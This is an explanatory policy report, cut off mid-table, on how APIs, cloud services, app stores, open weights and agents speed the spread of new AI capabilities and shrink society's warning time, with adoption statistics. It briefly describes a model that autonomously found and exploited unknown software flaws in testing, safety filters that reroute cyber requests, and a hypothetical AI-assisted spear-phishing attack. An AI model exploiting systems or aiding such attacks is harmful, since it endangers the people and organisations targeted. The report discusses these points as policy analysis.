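# How existing digital infrastructure shortens the warning time before AI impacts

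## What is warning time, and which part of it does infrastructure shorten?

Warning time is the time between the first credible public sign of an AI capability and its effects at scale. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding security flaws in software, even if nobody outside the company that built it can use it yet. Warning time matters in AI policy because institutions have to do much of their preparation in that time. Schools have to rewrite exams, banks have to change how they check a caller's identity, and legislatures have to pass laws. Warning times for earlier technologies tended to be long, because companies had to build power lines or sell the first computers before the technology could have much effect. AI systems are software that mostly runs in distant data centres, and potential users generally already have a phone or laptop and an internet connection.

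The claim is that a new AI capability reaches people sooner because it is delivered through equipment and accounts they already have, so society has less time to prepare.

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) made the first half of this claim in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They gave three reasons why people have adopted AI so fast: it is useful for a wide range of things, it is easy to use because people just type or speak, and it has "deployability on existing digital infrastructure". They thought that rapid improvement in the best models probably strengthens all three. This passage is only a sentence or two in an introduction, doesn't rank the three reasons, and comes from Anthropic, which sells the Claude AI models. It is also about adoption by people and firms, which doesn't show that the consequences come quickly too. A little further on, Appel and colleagues write that firms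 need time to restructure before they get the most out of a new technology.

### The channels

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines digital infrastructure broadly, as the services and facilities that computer-based technologies need to function, from hardware and networks to data centres. Here, the relevant parts are distribution channels, the existing routes by which software reaches users.

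An application programming interface (API) lets other software send requests to a model and get answers back. A firm that has built a product on an API can often try a newer model from the same developer by changing little more than the model's name in its code. Cloud services rent out computing power and software over the internet, so customers don't need their own machines. The large cloud services now sell access to AI models too. App stores are built into phones, where they install apps and keep them up to date. Enterprise software is what an organisation already pays for and its staff already use every day, such as office suites, databases and programming tools. Its makers can add an AI feature in an ordinary update.

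An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) are public. Copies can then spread without the developer's help, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall them.

### Four lags

Warning time consists of four lags: from demonstration to release, from release to access, from access to routine use, and from use to visible effect. Existing infrastructure mainly shortens the lag from release to access and, to a lesser extent, the lag from access to routine use.

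The demonstration is whatever first convinces outsiders that the capability exists, such as a published test result. Release comes when the developer makes the capability available beyond a small circle of testers and partners. The line between closed and released is blurry. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access, which are fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The developer decides how much time passes between demonstration and release. App stores and clouds do little to shorten this lag and may even lengthen it, since a developer who knows that a release will reach everyone on the first day has more reason to hold back.

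*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, because a developer can release a model that hardly anyone has the money, equipment or skill to run. One example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Running it on one's own machines, even at reduced numerical precision, takes at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Through an API, the same model cost $5 per million tokens of input and $16 per million of output in early 2025 (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anyone could download the weights, but most people had access to the model because other companies ran it in their data centres and sold its use online. The case that infrastructure shortens warning time is strongest here. The policy researcher Helen Toner's "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's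 appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, ends at about the point when people can buy this kind of access.

Organizations can have access to a capability for years before they rely on it. AI coding assistants took one to four years after release to become widespread among software developers, according to Bengio and colleagues, while healthcare AI systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Existing software can shorten part of this delay, because adding a feature to a program that staff already use can spare the firm a new contract and a new login. But it doesn't fix disorganized records, and Appel and colleagues suggest that getting the right information to a model may be what limits more sophisticated business uses.

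Then use has to add up to something an outsider can observe, like fewer job openings or more fraud. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar chain for harms, from development through diffusion, use and initial harm to impact. In its example, a criminal uses a new model to write spear-phishing messages (deceptive emails tailored to their targets), breaks into an arms manufacturer's systems and sells what they find to a state, which uses it in ways that kill people. The four-lag division splits the diffusion step into release and access, because ready-made channels speed up access but leave the release decision to the developer.

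The phishing example also shows that the four lags fit badly when one competent criminal can do the harm before a capability becomes routine across an economy. The wait between access and routine use then shrinks to the time the first able attacker needs, and quick access may remove most of the warning. The same capability can have a warning time of weeks for one effect and many years for another.

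AI researchers have expected the broadest economic effects to come decades after the capability itself exists. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical capability from operational deployment and societal transformation. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answers put machines that outperform humans at every task in 2047 and the full automation of labour in 2116. These dates are now outdated, and Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a question can move an answer by ten to fifteen years, but a gap of 69 years is hard to explain by framing. If the respondents were roughly right about the gap, most of the warning time before full automation comes after machines can outperform humans at every task, and existing digital infrastructure does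 least to shorten that period.

### Dates from a recent release

Anthropic's releases in spring 2026 give dates for the early lags. On 7 April, the company published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an account of how it had tested the model. In testing, the model had, on its own, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Largely for that reason, Anthropic decided against general release and gave the model only to selected partners for defensive work. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

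Many business customers could then use Fable 5 almost as soon as it was released. Anthropic made it available on its API immediately. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced it the same day, with one option that let customers use their AWS billing and login. The news site Outlook Respawn listed GitHub Copilot, Databricks and Microsoft Foundry among the other products that offered it.

Anthropic was unsure how much demand to expect, so it included Fable 5 in subscribers' plans only until 22 June and intended to charge extra after that until it had enough capacity. More importantly, the public did not get the capability that had caused the alarm in April. When filters on Fable 5 detect a request about cybersecurity, or most requests about biology and chemistry, an older, weaker model answers instead. The nine-week lag therefore applies to Mythos-level programming and office work, but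 not to autonomous hacking, which had not been generally released.

### A hypothetical example

Warning time is long or short only relative to response time, the time an institution needs to notice, decide and put a measure into force. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on AI systems with physical bodies, such as robots, gives a usefully strict version of response time, in which public statements and preliminary consultations alone do not end the lag. Slack is warning time minus response time.

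The figures below are hypothetical. They measure nothing, and serve only to show how the arithmetic behaves.

| Months | Without ready-made channels | With ready-made channels |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration to release | 6 | 6 |
| Release to access | 24 | 0.5 |
| Access to routine use | 36 | 18 |
| Use to visible effect | 12 | 12 |
| **Warning time** | **78** | **36.5** |
| Response time | 30 | 30 |
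| **Slack** | **48** | **6.5** |

Warning time falls by 53% and slack falls by 86%. Slack falls by a larger percentage because the institution needs 30 months to respond in both cases, so the whole loss comes out of the slack. If W is the original warning time and R the response time, the percentage loss of slack is the percentage loss of warning multiplied by W/(W − R), which here is 78/48, or about 1.6. The multiplier grows as the response time gets closer to the original warning time. For an institution that needed 40 months, slack would go from 38 months to minus 3.5, meaning the effects would arrive 3.5 months before the rule.

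The table assumes that the time to routine use halves, which is much more doubtful than its assumption of faster access. Faster access accounts for 23.5 of the 41.5 months lost and is easy to believe, given hosted models and launch-day availability. The halving accounts for the other 18. With faster access alone, the warning time is 54.5 months and the slack is 24.5 months, which is tighter than before but still workable. Adding the lags together also assumes that they happen one after another, but in practice some firms reach routine use before others have access.

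### When the clock starts late

The table measures warning time from the first public sign, but by then the developer may have been using the capability for some time. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, meaning that an AI system is made available only within the organisation that developed it. A system that only employees use doesn't produce the user reports, press coverage and outside research that a product on the market does, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to tell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes such systems as the ones AI researchers at large understand least.

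Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the system card came out. Six weeks is short, but the company largely controls the length of such a gap. In the hypothetical example, if the developer showed nothing until the day of release, the six months between demonstration and release would be lost, and slack would drop from 6.5 months to half a month. A regulator can also lose slack by waiting for deployment figures. If it starts work only when customers have access, 6.5 months have passed and no slack remains.

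Kwon and Casper add that internal use shapes what the public eventually gets, because companies use their most capable systems to speed up research on the next ones. Some effects of a capability could therefore begin before there is any warning of it.

### New users and new capabilities

AI as a whole spreads differently from a new capability among people who already use AI. Adoption figures, such as the 40% of US employees who report using AI at work in the survey that Appel and colleagues cite, count people who have started using AI. Each of them had to hear about it, get access to it and find a use for it. Someone who already uses an AI system every week skips most of these steps when the developer adds a new ability to it. They still need time to notice the ability and, if it comes only with a newer model, to switch to that model. The time existing users take to move from an old model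 to a new one is the upgrade lag.

The usage data that Appel and colleagues published provide a small piece of evidence on this. Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025 and a Research mode in April. The share of Claude.ai use that went on searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% in a February and March sample to 0.49% in an August sample, and the share for internet-based research rose from 0.003% to 0.27%. Appel and colleagues think the new features probably caused the increases, but they also changed the model that sorts conversations into categories between the two samples, which makes the comparison less reliable. The share for searching rose sixteenfold in about half a year, which is quick, though it was still only about one conversation in two hundred. A survey asking people whether they use AI would have missed any growth that came from existing users, who would have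 answered yes both times.

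## How does a new capability reach users through channels that already exist?

A new capability can reach users by at least seven routes, which differ mainly in who has to act. If the developer can make the change alone, millions of people can have the capability within a day or so. Some customers will take months if each has to test, approve or install something first.

| Route | Already in place | Still to be done | Who decides |
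|---|---|---|---|
| API | Working code, an account, a way to pay | Change the model's name | The customer's engineers, or the developer through an alias |
| Cloud service | Contract, logins, security approval | Host the model and enable it | The developer and the cloud company, then the customer's administrator |
| Consumer app | Installed app, user accounts | Connect the app to the new model | The developer |
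| Office suite | Licences, staff logins, documents | Switch the feature on | The suite's maker, unless an administrator switches it off |
| App store | Phones, store accounts | Find the app, install it, sign up | Each user, once the store has approved the app |
| Open weights | Download sites, rented chips | Download the model and run it | The developer once, then anyone |
| Agent | Websites, programs, logins | Give the agent access | The user, and sometimes the owner of the website or program |

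### Changing the model behind an API

An engineer can switch a program that uses an API to a new model in minutes by changing the model's name in the code. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights behind a model name and gives each updated version a new name, so customers stay on the old model unless they choose to switch.

An alias is a model name that the developer can later point at a different model. Google offers one for each family of its Gemini models, and it promised in *Continuing to bring you our latest models* to give customers two weeks' notice by email before changing what an alias points to. According to Google's API changelog, the company moved the alias for its Flash models to Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026, 35 days after that model's release. When it released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, it moved the alias the same day,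 so customers who used the alias got the new model without delay.

Google has also switched models for customers who had requested a specific one. On 8 October 2026, it withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was eight weeks old, and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Anthropic, by contrast, shuts off its old models. Under the policy in its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and requests to that model fail after the retirement date. The company retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after its release and Claude 3 Haiku after just over two years. Retirement limits how far behind customers of Anthropic's own API can fall, but an inattentive customer can still be a year or two behind.

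### Adding a model to a cloud service

Large organisations often can't open an account with an AI developer on the day a model comes out, because their lawyers and security staff have to approve new suppliers. A cloud company they already use has usually passed those checks. If that company adds the model to its catalogue, an administrator may only need to switch the model on. A cloud company can add a model on the day it is released, as AWS did with Fable 5.

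But the developer and the cloud company have to agree on terms first. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers API use on Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025, when Azure offered no Anthropic models. A firm that had approved only Azure couldn't get Anthropic's new Claude models through that channel.

Azure's customers moved quickly to GPT-4o when OpenAI released it in May 2024. The share of firms using each of the two most popular existing models had been fairly flat, but it immediately fell steeply. Part of the fall could come from new customers who started with GPT-4o and never used an older model. Still, Demirer and colleagues think Azure has more established companies among its customers than a start-up marketplace does, which suggests that fast switching isn't confined to enthusiasts.

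### Replacing the model in ChatGPT

In the clearest consumer case, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for signed-in ChatGPT users on 7 August 2025, replacing five older models. Nearly 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), and they didn't have to install anything to get it.

The GPT-5 rollout took slightly longer than a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "rolling out to everyone is taking a bit longer" and that API traffic had about doubled in 24 hours (9to5Mac, 2025). The component that chooses between quick answers and slower reasoning was also down for much of launch day. Small business teams began to get GPT-5 on 7 August, while large companies and universities had to wait until the following week.

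Besides giving people access to a new model, the switch led more of them to use reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering and so do better on hard problems. ChatGPT's paying users had been able to pick one from a menu for months, and free users could get one by selecting a "Think Longer" option. But most free users didn't know that OpenAI had more capable models, according to Engadget's *GPT-5 is here and it's free for everyone*. GPT-5 applied reasoning automatically when a question seemed to need it. Three days after the launch, Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the $20 Plus plan from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

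Many Plus subscribers had paid for access to reasoning models for months without using them. About one subscriber in six started within three days of OpenAI changing the default. These figures come from OpenAI and cover a launch weekend, when people try things out. Even after the change, 93% of free users did not use a reasoning model on a given day.

Some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and wanted the old model back, and OpenAI restored it as an option for paying users within days. Altman later told reporters that the company had learned a lesson about changing a product for so many users at once (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after the switch to GPT-5. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026).

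The 0.1% figure understates the resistance, because most users couldn't choose GPT-4o. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a 2025 study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that about 5% of ChatGPT users paid in April 2025. If that share had stayed about the same and the 0.1% refers to all users, roughly 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so every day. That is still a small group, and a consumer service can complete an upgrade in six months even when some customers object loudly.

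When OpenAI retired old models from ChatGPT, it left them available through its API. The same model can therefore have very different upgrade lags in a developer's own app and in products built on its API, because the developer controls the default in its app and API customers control the default in theirs.

### Office suites and app stores

An office suite works much like a consumer app, except that the customer's administrator can intervene. In January 2025 Google added its Gemini features to the business and enterprise plans of Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Docs and Meet. Until then, companies had bought Gemini as an add-on for $20 or more per user per month. Google raised the standard price to include it, by about $2 a month for a typical business plan. Over the following weeks, employees got the AI features in programs they already used.

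Before the change, companies had to choose to buy Gemini, but afterwards they had it unless they switched it off. Microsoft sold the full business version of its Copilot assistant as a separate licence for longer, so companies still had to choose to buy it. Google's method gives far more people access at once, but an employee can ignore a button in Gmail for years, as many ChatGPT users ignored the model menu. The number of employees with Gemini in their plan therefore measures how many have access to it, not how many use it.

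A new app has a harder start because it has no existing users whose default it can change. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. By 27 January its free chatbot was the top free app in Apple's US App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. Heavy news coverage made people aware of the app, but each user still had to install it and create an account. DeepSeek limited new registrations on 27 January and blamed malicious attacks on its service.

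DeepSeek's rise up the app store chart shows that a company with almost no Western customers could reach Western users in a week. Chart position reflects recent downloads, so it indicates how fast people installed the app, not how many kept using it. Regulators who watch only the established AI companies could miss a release like DeepSeek's. Governments can also use the store to restrict an app, as several did with DeepSeek.

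### Downloading open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies may sell access to it. Demirer and colleagues counted the companies offering to run models for customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers one connection to hundreds of models. The number rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because of newcomers running open-weight models. By then, at least ten companies were selling access to each of 14 open-weight models, while most closed models had a single seller.

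These companies compete on price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with similar test scores and other characteristics. A customer that one company turns away may be able to buy from another.

Most business users haven't switched to open-weight models, despite the low prices. These models accounted for about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, down from 45% in August. Because the developer can't recall downloaded copies, a company can run the same version indefinitely. This is convenient for a hospital that has tested one version carefully, but a flaw in the model's safeguards can also stay in use long after the developer has fixed it in a newer version.

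### Agents that use other people's software

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often using other software. One way to connect it to that software is to let it operate a screen. A program sends the model a picture of a web page, the model returns a click or some typing, and the program carries that out and sends the next picture. Google launched support for this in Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026. In June it added a version for Gemini 3.5 Flash that covers browsers, phones and desktop computers. The user decides to let the agent in. The website's owner doesn't have to prepare anything and may not know that the visitor is an agent.

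The Model Context Protocol is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. To make a service available through it, the owner writes a small program, called a server, that describes the data and actions the service offers. Any AI system that supports the standard can then use the service, if it has permission. Google added support for the standard to its Deep Research agent in April 2026. Writing and securing the server can take time, but the owner doesn't have to repeat this work for each new model.

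Existing connections may shorten warning time more than any other part of this route. Suppose a firm lets an AI agent read its customer records and send emails, but gives it only simple jobs because the underlying model often makes mistakes. If the developer replaces that model with a much better one, the new model has access to the same records and email account from its first day. Nobody has to approve that access again unless the firm's rules require it.

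Some agent upgrades require customers to rewrite code. On 17 September 2026 Google replaced its Antigravity agent, which writes and runs code. Customers who ran it on Google's computers and read only its final output had to change one name. Those who ran its tools on their own machines had to rewrite parts of their code, because Google had renamed the tools and changed how the agent edits files. They had 18 days before the old version was due to shut down.

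### How fast do existing users upgrade?

Epoch AI looked at weekly token use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter and found that nearly all paid use moved to the newest model within two months. It attributed much of this speed to existing infrastructure, which developers can plug a new model into almost immediately. By comparison, the upgrade from iOS 17 to iOS 18 took five weeks to reach about half of eligible iPhones and about five months to reach 70%.

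The comparison is rough because one figure counts tokens and the other counts phones, and a busy company can use as many tokens as thousands of small customers. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, listed the ten public apps that used the most tokens in a week of April 2025. Two coding assistants, Cline and Roo Code, accounted for 79% of those apps' tokens. If the users of two such apps switch to a new model, the token total shifts too, whatever the smaller customers do.

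A model's share of use can also mislead when total use is growing. If existing customers keep using 100 units of an old model while new customers use 300 units of its successor, the old model's share drops to 25% even though nobody has upgraded.

Most early use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks like real upgrading from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released 3.7 on 24 February 2025, and Demirer and colleagues compared usage in the 20 days before and after. Use of 3.5 fell by nearly as much as use of 3.7 rose. A few months later, Claude 4 Sonnet replaced some use of 3.7 in the same way, but 20 days after its release many customers were still using 3.7.

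Google's models followed a different pattern. When Gemini 2.0 Flash came out, no existing model lost noticeable use, and the new model seems to have brought in additional work. Gemini 2.0 Flash's share of Gemini tokens fell from 100% to under half within about a month of the first Gemini 2.5 releases, but it was still the most used Gemini model when Epoch AI wrote. The two-month figure comes from Anthropic's customers on one marketplace, so it shouldn't be applied to AI users in general.

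Those customers are also not typical AI users. OpenRouter serves mainly developers who build apps, many of them at start-ups, and programming makes up nearly half of its recent token use. It has no data on people who use ChatGPT or Claude through OpenAI's and Anthropic's own apps. Even within OpenRouter, some users upgraded faster than others. Programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, right after each release, whereas people using models for marketing and trivia had still not moved to the latest version of their favourite model by late 2025.

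### What the 2026 figures add

Newer data from companies' bills show more continued use of old models. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks its customers' spending on AI. Willison (2026) published Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models for July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, accounted for 28.0% of that spending, and Claude Opus 5, released only on 24 July, accounted for 3.5%. Three older Opus models together accounted for 9.3%.

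The listed figures add up to just 63%, so it isn't clear where the rest of the money went, but they can be compared with each other. In roughly the second month after Opus 4.8 came out, it and its successor accounted for 77% of spending on the listed Opus models, with the rest going to older ones. That is a quick upgrade by the standards of most business software. It is well short of the nearly complete shift that Epoch AI saw on OpenRouter, though spending and tokens aren't quite the same measure.

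The most capable model, Claude Fable 5, had a much slower start. About a month after launch, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. The sample leans towards technology companies, so Ramp expects uptake was even lower elsewhere. By late August, the model's share of spending had stalled at around 11%, according to Ramp data reported in *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?* (Nusca, 2026).

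OpenRouter's figures support the same conclusion. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tunguz (2026) compared weekly use of its top models with their test scores between November 2025 and May 2026. About 84% of the tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below the best one available. His data exclude what customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which probably makes the best models look less popular than they are.

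Many customers in 2026 looked at the best model and decided that they didn't need it, and some of them may skip it altogether. An upgrade lag can therefore reflect a choice not to upgrade, as well as the wait to switch that Epoch AI's figure suggests. A forecast that assumes every user has the best available capability two months after release would be badly wrong for ordinary office work.

Low average uptake is reassuring only about effects that need millions of users, and a dangerous capability can do harm with ten. Even 6% of tokens is a great deal of use for a company of Anthropic's size, and an attacker who needs the best model can be among the first to pay for it.

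### What slows an upgrade

Price is the most obvious limit on Fable 5's adoption. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 5, which Anthropic said came close to it in performance. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes firms that set cheaper models as the company-wide default. The share of tokens going to the most expensive families (Opus, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) had fallen to 45% from a peak of 53% in August. A default can therefore slow an upgrade for a whole company as easily as OpenAI's default sped one up. Price cuts speed upgrades, and the average price that Ramp's customers paid per token fell by 41% between March and September 2026.

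Testing a new model takes longer than changing the name. The model may be better on average but worse at the one job a customer needs, for example if it phrases an answer in a way the next program can't read. Engineers check for this with regression tests, which rerun old tasks to see whether anything has broken. Google Cloud advises customers to test every critical feature before switching models, and Anthropic recommends thorough tests well before the old one is retired.

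Sometimes a request written for an old model fails on the new one. Many programs set a "temperature", a number that controls how random a model's answers are. Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards return an error if a customer sets it to anything but the standard value. If a firm had tuned this number for Opus 4.6 and then changed only the model's name, its software would have stopped working.

For these reasons developers often advise customers to pin a version, which means naming one exact model instead of using an alias. Anthropic gave this advice in 2025 for software in daily use, even though it usually moved its own aliases to a new version within a week. Pinning protects a working product, so careful customers are the least likely to use aliases, the quickest way to get a new model through an API. ChatGPT workspaces for large business customers move to the newest models automatically,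 but an administrator can keep some older ones for a limited time, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

Customers that already use many models can try a new one on a small part of their work the afternoon it becomes available, instead of switching everything at once. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a service for reaching AI models, and its high-volume customers use more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*. In the Azure data for mid-2025, however, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work with one.

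A shortage of computing capacity delays some upgrades before customers can decide whether to use them. According to Roytburg, Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them. Customers already had phones that could reach those models through an app, but OpenAI didn't have enough chips in its data centres to answer the requests. Developers ration their capacity with rate limits, which cap how much each customer can use in a minute or a day.

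These limits affect free users most. In April 2025 about 95% of ChatGPT's users didn't pay, and they mainly used GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. By Epoch AI's figures, the paying share fell from 5.5% in January 2024 (6 million of 110 million users) to 4% in April 2025 (20 million of 500 million). Most new users were therefore getting the weaker models, so the total number of ChatGPT users was a poor guide to how many people had the best capabilities.

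That 95% figure became a poor guide to access when GPT-5 launched. GPT-5 was the first reasoning model that OpenAI made the default for free users and, according to Fortune (2025), the first they could use at all. Free users had a low usage limit, after which they were switched to the smaller GPT-5 mini. At launch, only subscribers to the $200-a-month plan got the strongest version, GPT-5 Pro. Someone who wants help with one difficult letter can now use nearly the best model for free, but running an agent all day still requires paying, which can be expensive at Fable 5's prices.

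## How much faster is AI spreading, and is infrastructure the reason?

Americans adopted ChatGPT about four times as fast as the history of household technology would suggest. AI's lead over the internet is much smaller, and firms may not be adopting AI any faster than they adopted the internet. The phones and internet connections people already had almost certainly account for part of the speed, since nobody had to buy a device to try ChatGPT. But existing phones and connections explain little of why some people, firms and countries now use AI far more than others.

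### A century of household technology

Epoch AI compared ChatGPT with technologies in US homes, from electricity to the internet, using data from Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig. Electricity took about four decades to get from almost no homes to 70% of them, and the telephone took about six. According to Epoch AI's fitted trend lines, the time to reach 70% of homes fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000, but the time to reach 10% did not fall.

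Epoch AI thinks better infrastructure probably explains part of the fall. It may also explain why only the later stages got faster, since better roads and networks most help the people who would otherwise wait longest. Farm households, for example, had to wait for power lines and got electricity more than 30 years after cities did, according to Appel and colleagues.

ChatGPT spread quickly from the start. If it had followed the trend, 10% of Americans would have been using it after about 8 years and 30% after about 10.5 years. Epoch AI estimates that 10% were using it every week in just under two years, and 30% about six months after that. In these data, the time to reach the first 10% did not get shorter over a century of improving infrastructure, so the trend can't explain ChatGPT's early speed.

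The comparison has two weak points. Epoch AI used only technologies that had reached 70% of homes by 2005, when the data end, which leaves out the internet, the most obvious comparison. The historical data also count households with at least one user, while the ChatGPT figures count individual people. With an average of 2.5 people per household, 10% of people could mean 10% to 25% of households, depending on how many users live together, so counting people makes ChatGPT's spread look slower than it was.

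Other problems make AI's spread look faster than it is. Opening a free website once a week is a much smaller step than buying a washing machine. Epoch AI also estimated the number of American users from the US share of visits to the ChatGPT website, which overstates the number if Americans visit more often than other users. Daily use was lower, at 7.4% of Americans in March 2025, more than two years after launch. Still, correcting for these problems seems unlikely to raise the estimate from two years to eight.

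ChatGPT stands out less when compared with other free websites and apps, which resemble it more than a washing machine does. According to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion users, TikTok 49, Instagram 92 and Facebook 103. ChatGPT's real lead is somewhat larger, because OpenAI counts weekly users and the other companies counted monthly users. But for about its first two and a half years, TikTok had more users than ChatGPT did at the same age.

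OpenAI's Adam Fry said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users, up from 1 billion two months earlier, in an early November interview quoted in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). OpenAI had already given the 1.2 billion figure in late September, but it described them as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include people who use only its other products. The company had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025 and did so about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

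### People, workers and firms

The best US survey data on the use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) come from the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who have surveyed adults aged 18 to 64 since August 2024. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) describes their method and early results. The share of adults who use generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). Over the same period, the share of employed adults who use it for work rose from 33.3% to 45.2%.

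The August 2026 results on Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* were lower, at 60.8% of adults and 40.5% of workers. The figure for workers had dropped almost five points since spring. The drop may be noise, since the figure also fell two points in late 2024 and then recovered, but it is a reason not to assume that growth will continue at its earlier rate.

A smaller share of firms than of workers use AI, at least by official figures. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives the latest results from the Census Bureau's regular survey of US employers. The share of these firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began to ask about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to 17%. Hardly any of that seven-point increase can have come from firms starting to use AI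 that month. By October 2026 the share had reached 24%.

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on what a survey asks. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI for some business purpose in early 2025, but only 4% used it to produce goods or services. Estimates also depend on who answers. In a survey of senior executives they cite, 78% of US firms used AI. However, large firms seem to be overrepresented, and the executives were first asked about their own AI use, which may have influenced their answers about the firm.

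Using Ramp's data on corporate card spending, Epoch AI estimated that nearly 40% of US businesses were paying for AI in mid-2025. It adjusted the figures to match the national mix of industries, but Ramp's customers may still be early adopters within each industry.

Frequency also matters when measuring AI use among workers. In February 2026, the polling company Gallup asked 23,717 US employees how often they used AI in their jobs. Half used it at some point in the year, but only 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

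| US measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 60.8% | August 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at work at least once a year | 50% | February 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Businesses that pay for AI | nearly 40% | Mid-2025 |
| Employees who use AI at work daily or weekly | 28% | February 2026 |
| Employers that use AI in any business function | 24% | October 2026 |
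| Employers that use AI to produce goods or services | 10% | October 2025 |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 |

People can use the same survey from the same month to argue that AI is everywhere, by quoting 60.8%, or that it is marginal, by quoting 5.3%.

A larger share of workers than of firms use AI, but the gap is hard to measure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 18% of firms and 41% of workers were using AI at the end of 2025. Some employees use AI without their employer's knowledge. The Census Bureau's figure for firms also gives a three-person shop the same weight as a company with thousands of employees, so it can stay low even when many people work for firms that use AI.

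AI use is also less extensive than the headline figures suggest. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of work tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them.

### When did the clock start?

How fast a technology appears to spread also depends on when we start counting. Bick, Blandin and Deming count from the first mass-market product, and found that generative AI had spread faster at work than the personal computer. When they included use at home, its lead over both the PC and the internet was wider. In an earlier draft, they had found that it only kept pace with the PC at work. According to the Harvard tracker, generative AI has now reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that PCs took.

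Esposito and Zhang start earlier, dividing the history of each technology into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard, meaning the product that brought it to the general public. For electricity, the breakthrough was Edison's lamp and his first power station (1879–82), and the first usable product was the transmission line from Niagara Falls (1896). For computing, they chose the microprocessor (1971), the first ready-made home computers (1977) and the IBM PC (1981). For AI, they chose AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that drew attention to neural networks, then OpenAI's GPT-2 language model (February 2019) and ChatGPT (November 2022).

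Electricity took 14 years to go from breakthrough to product, while computing and AI each took about six. Going from product to mass standard took 4 years for computing and 3.7 for AI.

Counting from the first usable product makes AI look considerably slower:

| Technology | Share of workers using it | Years since first usable product | Years since mass-market product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 46% in 1993 | 16 | 12 |
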